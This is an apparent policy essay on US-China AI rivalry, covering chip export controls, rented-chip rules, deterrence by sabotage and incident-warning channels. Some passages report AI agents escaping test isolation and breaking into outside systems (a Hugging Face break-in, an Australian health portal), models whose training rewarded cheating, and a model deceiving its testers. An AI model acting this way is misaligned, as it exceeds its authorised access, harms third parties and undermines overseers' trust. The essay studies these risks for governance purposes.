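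The third danger is loss of control. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and that such systems could help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. This assumes that a race wouldn't attract enough extra money and staff to safety research to make up for the lost time. They think it wouldn't, because competitors would put most of their effort into capabilities.

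They also argue that alignment would remove only one of several dangers. A government with a perfectly obedient AGI could still use it to oppress people, or provoke a rival into war. Companies could gradually hand so much work to AI that humans lose their influence, even if every system does what its owner wants. Laws and institutions, which change slowly, have to deal with these problems.

Rendall and colleagues also worry that under Aschenbrenner's plan, an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. For the plan to work, China would have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable losses. The president would also have to want to use the American lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that Trump does. The White House Accord of September 2026 is some evidence of concern, but it doesn't commit the government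 to slow down at any point.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much a country would gain by winning. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. Spies can steal a model's weights, competitors can train their own systems on its answers, and a desperate rival can resort to sabotage. IAPS emphasises the possibility that a country with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals' AI programmes and turn the lead into economic and then military dominance. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether any country can gain a large lead, and less about what that lead would be worth.

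Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their conclusions as payoffs: each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and if only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a state gains nothing from it if its rival holds back. But the state loses nothing by racing in that case, and it does better by racing if its rival races. With these payoffs, a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race, unless its own restraint makes the rival's restraint more likely.

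Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that a state's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back, and their case for restraint depends on this. Suppose the outcome is worth 3 to a state if its rival holds back, whether or not the state itself races. If the rival races, the outcome is worth 1 if the state also races and 0 if it doesn't. If the rival has a 70% chance of holding back when it sees restraint and a 20% chance when it sees racing, restraint is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If restraint raised the chance only to 40%, it would be worth 1.2, and racing would be better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against placing much weight on their specific numbers. They also suggest that human extinction might be much worse than defeat, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

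Some safety work makes sense on either view. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that discovers how to align one has reason to share the method. Even a government determined to win could accept this, since an uncontrolled Chinese system would threaten Americans too. It would still have to decide which methods it could publish without making its rival's AI more capable.

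## Competing through chip controls, technological leads and threats of sabotage

A government that decides to compete over advanced AI can restrict its rival's supply of chips, try to keep a technological lead, or threaten to sabotage projects it considers dangerous. None of these measures directly makes an AI system safer. Chip controls slow a rival down, a lead gives the country in front time that it may or may not use to make its systems safer, and a threat of sabotage helps only if the rival gives way. An adviser has to work out how each measure would make war or loss of control less likely, since a measure can hurt a rival without reducing either risk.

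### How American chip controls have changed

Under US export controls, a company that wants to sell a listed chip to a listed country must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which gives the United States influence over sales between foreign companies.

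The first of these controls, in October 2022, aimed to stop China from obtaining advanced chips, developing supercomputers and making its own advanced semiconductors, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. Later revisions tried to close loopholes in the earlier rules. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that in October 2023 BIS stopped testing how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and began testing performance density, a measure of computing power relative to chip size. Under the old test, a manufacturer could make a chip exportable by slowing its connections while keeping most of its computing power. BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers could order through intermediaries. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of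 Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes a later revision that extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the purpose of the export controls as restricting "China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". The rules gave Chinese laboratories no benefit for testing their models carefully. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to rewarding caution. It offered large clusters of chips and the best American models to companies and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule and has now rescinded it.

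Washington has also loosened its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial, under which officials normally refuse licences, with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to half the volume that goes to users in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

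Trade talks have affected the controls too. In November 2025 BIS suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. Bessent announced the suspension as part of negotiations with China, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). A government can't count on controls to preserve a lead if it also trades them for other concessions.

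### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It changed this position on 16 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

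TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With 16-bit numbers, that is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At peak speed, 750 chips would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which New York's law begins to cover a model. Real training runs are well below peak speed, so they would take even longer. The rule therefore applies long before a customer has rented enough chips to train a leading model in a useful time.

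The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones. A company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites without exceeding it. Those chips would be awkward for training one large model but suitable for running many copies of an existing one.

BIS has tried to stop suppliers from claiming ignorance of forbidden uses. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, and that the rule also covers customers that train models for a restricted company. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS presumes that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if a data centre refuses to say who its customers are. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and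 Brazil now need licences as well, although US-headquartered companies can avoid this by filing monthly reports.

The rule may be vulnerable to a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. A company challenging the rule could cite that request.

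Rented chips have a safety advantage over sold ones. An operator in Malaysia can see how much power a customer uses and can cut the customer off. American officials can do neither once an H200 is in a Chinese data centre. A policy that licenses sales and restricts rentals may limit the total computing power China obtains, but it pushes the remaining use to places where outsiders see less of it.

### Smuggling, substitutes and copying

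Successful smuggling leaves little public evidence, so its scale is hard to estimate. BIS says the five newly listed countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there might pass chips on to forbidden customers. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. An alleged Chinese spy at the centre of a scandal at Nvidia had links to Megaspeed, a customer that US officials reportedly wanted to put on a restricted list. Governments evidently take diversion seriously, but this evidence doesn't establish how much computing power China gains.

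Bessent has reported "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, and said the Chinese were trying to build their own chip industry and were "probably many years behind". He was defending the administration's policy and gave no figures. If he is right about the orders, the licensed sales have helped Chinese AI less than critics feared. They have also done less to keep China dependent on American chips, which was a common argument for allowing them. Tighter controls could speed up China's shift to domestic chips by guaranteeing its chipmakers a market.

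A developer can also use distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. It needs access to the stronger model and enough chips for the training, but this can take far fewer chips than developing the original did. Chip controls therefore make distillation harder without preventing it. Stealing the stronger model's weights would save even more work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax" and think well-resourced states can get at their information. If they are right, a government that wants to stay ahead might gain more by paying for better security at its own laboratories than by adding another country to a licensing list. Better security would also keep a dangerous model away from people who would run it without safeguards.

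### How far ahead the United States is

Public estimates of the American lead range from months to many years, partly because they measure different things. Bessent's "many years" referred to chips. Hendrycks and Khoja report that two of their critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, put the two countries' overall AI capabilities months apart. That estimate dates from 2025, and both countries have released much stronger models since.

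Both claims could be true. A country that makes poor chips can still train good models if it imports, rents or stockpiles better ones, learns from published research and copies its rivals. The gap in models is then much smaller than the gap in manufacturing, though it could widen if the country lost access to foreign chips.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models also differ. Suppose an American company releases a model in January, and the first Chinese model to match its score on a certain test comes out in August. The gap appears to be seven months, but it is ten if the American company had been using its model internally since the previous October. If the Chinese developer prepared its model specifically for that test, the gap in ordinary work could be longer. If a Chinese company was keeping a better model to itself, the gap would be shorter. Outsiders can date releases,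 but they usually have to guess what laboratories are using internally.

The number of copies of a model that a country can run also matters. Two countries might have equally good models, but if one has ten times as many chips, it can put ten times as many AI agents to work on research. This is the gap that chip controls affect most directly, and the one that would matter most in an intelligence explosion. An adviser who tells a minister that the country is "seven months ahead" should say which gap the figure describes and give the range of estimates behind it.

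### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner's case for winning the race includes a promise to "cash in" part of the lead by slowing down to work on safety while still finishing first. For example, a country with a four-month lead that delays three months for safety work has one month left. If spies or careless staff then leak research that saves the rival two months, the rival is a month ahead.

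Chip controls could help by slowing the rival. If they cut its speed by a third, the four months of work it needs to catch up would take six months. After the same leak, it would have two months of work left, which would take three.

| Rival's speed | Leak | Time the rival needs to catch up | Lead after a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 4 months | 1 month |
| Normal | Worth 2 months | 2 months | −1 month |
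| Two-thirds | None | 6 months | 3 months |
| Two-thirds | Worth 2 months | 3 months | 0 |

Even effective controls leave no margin in the last row, so a government that plans to use its lead for a delay needs that lead to be secure as well as large. It also needs to know how large the lead is. If the lead is equally likely to be two, four or six months, a three-month delay would have a one-in-three chance of losing it. Officials who fear that outcome may decide not to delay at all.

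The lead must also be long enough for the safety work required. Three months could be enough to repair a known flaw in a monitoring system, but perhaps not to find out why a model deceives its testers. The country must also stop early enough to use its lead, which requires tests that reveal the danger before the model becomes too capable to control.

Domestic rivalry can also prevent a delay. A company may be four months ahead of any Chinese competitor but only three weeks ahead of another American one. It can't use the national lead to slow down on its own, because it would bear most of the losses and its domestic rival would overtake it. The government would have to slow all the leading companies together, using something like a legal power to halt training, which few governments have created so far.

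Willingness to give up some of the lead looks like the weakest condition. Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are already using in cyberattacks. On that view, any delay weakens the defence. The White House Accord commits nobody to slow down, and Anthropic has dropped its own pledge to pause. Individual companies can stop work for a few weeks after an accident, but that gives up only a little of their own lead over competitors and does not show whether the country would risk its lead over China. A government that meant to follow Aschenbrenner's plan could say in advance how many months of its lead it would give up and which test result would oblige it to do so.

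A larger lead may also make the rival less willing to hold back, as it does in Roussel and colleagues' model. A lead that would let the United States slow down safely could therefore give China a stronger reason not to slow down.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would have reason to disrupt the project before it was finished. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Where each great power can disrupt the others' projects, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

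The name MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but MAIM is a threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect it to hold for some years, until states can replace it with arrangements they can verify.

The threatened response escalates from covert sabotage of the AI project, to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on its facilities, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. At each step, the threatened state has a chance to back down, and the attacker can see whether it needs to go further.

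Hendrycks and Khoja give one clear example of conduct that would justify disruption, an "intelligence recursion" in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human involvement. To keep the situation stable, they want states to explain their escalation steps, keep discussing what they would not tolerate, and accept inspections. They also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing a bid for dominance.

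Threats of sabotage can work only if states can see one another's progress, roughly agree on what is forbidden and carry out attacks that stop a project. Critics have doubts about all three conditions.

### Can states see a red line being crossed?

In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. He considers its main flaw to be that it lacks a red line other states can monitor. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model's abilities can grow after training. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

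Even with Anthropic's permission to work inside the company, METR's researchers could give only a wide range for how much its progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from outside, and its government might start a conflict based on that judgement.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines needn't be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But the automation of research has no obvious starting moment, so it would be harder to notice than a blackout, which both sides would see at once. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a rival would have time to respond, because in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. The rival would still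 have to detect the recursion early to use that time.

They expect inspections to fill the gap, and the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can see only after inspectors arrive. It would have to threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or targets outside AI, and few states give in easily to such blackmail.

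### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

Sabotage may only delay an AI project. Developers can restore a model from a saved copy, and attacks on many separate sites are unlikely to reach them all. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the strategy games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. He admits that the sample is small, and players in a game don't face real losses.

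Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its AI programme, because it loses the programme whether it stops or is successfully sabotaged.

An example with invented numbers shows how hard this makes it to deter a state. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the state, stopping is worth 0, and it loses 5, mostly in wasted money, if sabotage ends its project. The threat deters it only if sabotage succeeds more than 95% of the time. If sabotage succeeds half the time, the state must expect to lose more than 100 from a successful attack to be deterred. Damage to data centres alone would hardly cause a loss that large, so the attacker would have to threaten something closer to war. Specialists call a threat to make the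 project fail deterrence by denial, and a threat to inflict greater harm deterrence by punishment. Abecassis thinks that MAIM would slide from denial towards punishment, which is usually less stable.

The calculation also assumes that the rival stops too. If the state expects the rival to win whenever it does not win itself, and values that defeat at −50, sabotage that works half the time has to harm it by more than 150 to deter it. A threat therefore deters better when the country making it also promises to hold back.

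Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less risky methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. This is a reasonable defence, but of a more modest proposal, in which sabotage only hinders dangerous projects. The original argument was that no state could expect to finish one. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that deterrence would probably slow AI development rather than halt it permanently. It considers the strategy most worthwhile if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close.

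### Would states carry out the threat?

Rendall and colleagues cite the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, among others who doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over its AI. If governments are reluctant because they don't believe in superintelligence, they are also less prepared for a loss of control. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney are also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubting that powerful states have the foresight to act in time and that states could reliably retaliate or tell who had attacked them.

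Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need no special foresight, because they already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. This is a good answer about preparation, but political leaders decide whether to attack a nuclear power, and an agency's plans don't show that leaders would use them.

They also say, less convincingly, that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who did the damage, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out. A state that mistakes sabotage for an engineering fault learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. Mistaking a fault for sabotage would be more dangerous. OpenAI needed days to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own agents. If a similar accident hit a Chinese government laboratory during a crisis, officials in Beijing might have to decide within hours whether the United States had begun to escalate.

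### Vulnerability or resilience

The critics disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. MAIM depends on these projects staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* explains that if they became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes and would have no milder way to show that they were serious.

Some RAND researchers would rather make sabotage less attractive by making it less damaging. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry and proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

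A practical advantage of resilience is that governments want some of it anyway. The measures that protect a model's weights from theft also make covert sabotage harder, so a state can't easily keep criminals out while leaving its projects vulnerable to a rival's sabotage. But resilience does nothing to slow a reckless project. If China had good reason to think an American company was about to lose control of a superintelligence, a sturdier American data centre would make the problem worse for both countries because the project would be harder to stop.

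Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, since states that feared a rival's superintelligence might attack even if no one had written a theory about it. That is fair, but a doctrine also affects what leaders consider acceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more tolerant of disrupting AI projects. If that happens before anyone can observe the projects reliably, governments will find it easier to justify an attack but will have no better evidence that one is needed.

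Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals could more easily see when this line was crossed and would have more time to respond. But it would delay some of AI's benefits, and both governments would have to give up projects that are not yet dangerous. This is close to a treaty backed by threats, and neither government has shown any interest in one so strict.

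### Signs that a measure is making things worse

A government can list in advance the changes that would suggest a competitive measure is backfiring.

| Measure | Warning sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | The rival's government pools its chips in a secret national project | A state that was not racing may have started |
| Chip controls | Restricted companies move their work to domestic data centres | Outsiders can see and influence less of it |
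| Keeping a lead | Developers shorten safety tests whenever a rival releases a strong model | The country is protecting its lead instead of spending it |
| Threat of sabotage | The rival buries, scatters or militarises its data centres | Limited attacks lose their effect and only severe ones remain |
| Threat of sabotage | Officials blame unexplained faults on foreign attackers | An accident could lead to retaliation |

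Any of these could have another cause. China might pool its chips because its own research had made superintelligence seem close, or a company might move to a domestic data centre because it was cheaper. Timing can help separate the explanations, as can the reasons officials give when they ask for money or loosen a rule. Taiwan needs particular attention because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. More frequent military pressure there after a new chip control would be a reason to review the control, even if it was slowing Chinese AI as intended.

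The first evidence of how the rule on rented chips is working should come in February 2027, when the 90-day period to obtain a licence ends for data centres that already serve restricted companies. BIS could ask operators that lose customers where those customers moved their computing work. If most of it moved to small unconnected sites or to data centres inside China, the rule would have made Chinese AI more expensive to build and harder for American officials to monitor.

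## Opening talks between rival governments

On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted China's access to rented chips. Three days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed AI safety. Rivals can talk about a technology's dangers while competing over it, but they need subjects both can discuss without giving much away.

### Choosing a first agenda

An adviser can assess any proposed topic by asking whether both governments share the danger, whether useful talks would reveal military or commercial secrets, and whether each government could act on what it learned without trusting the other. Trust matters most at the start, when the two governments have no agreed way to check each other's promises.

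| Topic | Do both share the danger? | Secrets at risk | Useful without trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of AI incidents | Yes, if the incident can cross borders | Some, about the developer and the flaw | Yes |
| Methods of testing models | Yes | Few in procedures, many in results | Yes |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Yes | Few, for a general promise | Mostly |
| Human control of other military decisions | Partly | Many | No |
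| Terrorist misuse | Yes, but they disagree about who is a terrorist | Some, about intelligence sources and weak points | Mostly |
| Alignment research | Yes | Depends on the method | Yes, for published findings |

Incident warnings work well between rival governments because the recipient can check them. If China warned that a runaway AI agent was attacking a certain kind of hospital software, American hospitals could search their systems for signs of the attack. The United States would lose little by checking, even if it suspected a trick.

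Rival governments can discuss testing procedures more easily than test results. They can compare how they isolate a model during a test, a precaution that failed at OpenAI in July. But a government that reports that a model can break into a certain power-station controller also reveals that the controller is vulnerable. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes a related topic, what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could enforce its own requirements at home.

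*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to joint research, considering whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, pass on sensitive information, or give a partner opportunities to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols (agreed safety procedures) may be suitable areas. Verification also suits rivals because neither is likely to accept an inspection device that the other designed alone.

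Alignment research is harder to classify, because a method that makes AI more obedient can also make it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, came partly from safety research and helped turn language models into successful chatbots. Rivals could begin by sharing findings about failures. For instance, OpenAI's discovery that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating helps other developers look for the same problem without giving them a better model.

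Rival governments need little trust to agree to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. A government that let software launch them would be in danger if the software malfunctioned, so it has reason to keep the promise whatever its rival does. In other military decisions, however, a commander who waits for human approval could lose to a faster one who doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does. Liao also sees a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Officers from both countries could write such scenarios together without describing their real weapons.

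Talks on terrorism could stall over which groups count as terrorists. The United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists in 2020, but China still considers it a terrorist organisation. Governments would find it easier to discuss a particular means of attack, such as using AI to design a pathogen, than who might carry it out.

### What the United States and China have agreed

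American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and each government issued its own account. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their written accounts, making it the clearest commitment in the record, though it includes no way to check compliance.

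Trump returned to the subject during his state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following week, a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). There was much mistrust around the visit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole and found that both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

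Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip controls out of the proposal. Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September, and the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks.

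Stan (2026) quotes the American text, a White House fact sheet, in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarises the Chinese release. The table compares the two texts and adds the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting in November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
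| Talks agreed in September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents", undefined | For "AI-related incidents", undefined |
| Human control, Shenzhen | No major military operation without a human involved (Bessent, on television) | AI must always remain under human control; no military limits named |

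According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese release still calls it artificial intelligence. Someone who read the American term in the stricter sense that researchers use might conclude that the channel covers nothing that exists yet. The governments could avoid this confusion by listing events that require a warning, such as an AI agent entering a foreign network without permission.

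According to the Chinese release, the two militaries will also sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). No written statement includes the more specific military understanding that Bessent reported, although the leaders did put other things in writing. Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia signed up to a joint declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*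 (2026).

Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons but is much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Under the first reading, AI could choose hundreds of targets after a single human decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An adviser should therefore treat the understanding as a reported intention and ask both governments for a written text.

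Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. This is a change of tone, since Trump has usually opposed regulating AI. But he didn't say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), so officials can't yet prepare for them.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the dialogue's next session. As of early December, it is unclear from the public record whether the session took place. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary still described it as upcoming, so the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen evidently did not count as the session.

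### Designing an incident channel

A government can't warn a rival about an incident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. American rules leave a large gap, because state laws require companies to report to state officials, and the White House Accord doesn't require any reports to the government. A federal duty to report escapes from test environments would give the US government information to share through the channel.

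The two governments must then agree which incidents call for a warning. Triolo suggests warning the other side when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, based on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

Suppose, for illustration, that American companies report 1,000 incidents a year, ten of which threaten China. With a low threshold for warning Beijing, the United States might send 100 warnings, including all ten, but the other 90 would be unnecessary and the staff who receive them may stop reading closely. With a high threshold, it might send only eight warnings, six of them about dangerous incidents, and leave the other four dangerous incidents unreported. The governments could use both thresholds, with a weekly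 written notice for unauthorised access and an urgent message for serious harm.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, which call for different messages. A government responsible for an accident has good reason to say what happened. After an attack, a government may be the culprit or may not know who is, and a channel can't force it to confess. Warnings about accidents are therefore the better place to start.

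#### Who answers and what they disclose

As of mid-November, public statements had not named the staff who would operate the channel or explained what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September talks as part of wider trade negotiations, so AI had the attention of two powerful officials. But finance officials can't be expected to interpret an AI agent's activity overnight, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the talks. Triolo recommends dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Sisson proposes quickly warning both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure.

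A useful first message could be short:

- when the incident began and whether it is continuing
- what kinds of systems it has affected
- how the recipient can recognise it on its own networks
- how confident the sender is about the cause
- when the sender will write again

The sender needn't reveal how it trained the model or explain a software flaw that nobody has fixed. Describing such a flaw could help the recipient attack other systems, so it is usually safer to describe the traces an intruder leaves behind. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The agreement could also specify that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility, since a government may send nothing if it expects its message to be used as evidence against it.

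#### Late and mistaken warnings

The Hugging Face break-in shows how an honest government could mislead a rival. Suppose Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, and Beijing had asked Washington on 16 July whether American AI was responsible. An American official who called OpenAI that day would probably have answered no, because OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until four days later. When the truth came out, Chinese officials might have thought the answer was a lie. A government answering such a question should therefore explain what it has checked so far, rather than simply confirm or deny.

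VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel that lets governments ask questions as well as send warnings would help in such a case, because the victim often notices an intrusion before the agent's developer does.

In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Because this included unexplained incidents, a government did not have to finish its investigation before notifying the other. A channel for AI warnings could adopt the same rule, let the sender mark a warning as provisional, and require the sender to correct it after learning more.

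Governments also delay warnings out of embarrassment. After the Chernobyl accident on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. An AI incident may leave no trace that other countries can detect. To discourage delay, the two governments could record when each developer first told its own authorities about an incident, and review once a year how long each government then took to warn the other, so that both could at least see repeated delays.

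A government might deliberately send a false warning to make its rival shut down valuable systems. The recipient should therefore be required only to acknowledge and investigate a warning, not to act on it.

### What nuclear hotlines teach

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which operators tested every hour. It carried text rather than speech so that each side had time to translate a message and consider its reply. Written messages would also suit AI incidents, because technical details are easy to mishear.

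The link worked only if both governments answered, and Chinese officials have often declined to. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and the American ambassador struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to him. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

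In the 2023 case, refusing to talk was a way of protesting. In other cases, officials on duty may lack permission to say anything before their leaders have decided on a position. More telephones won't solve either problem, but a technical channel might help if its staff had standing permission to acknowledge a warning and exchange facts, while political leaders remained free to refuse a call. Both governments would have to agree in advance that acknowledging a warning is not a concession.

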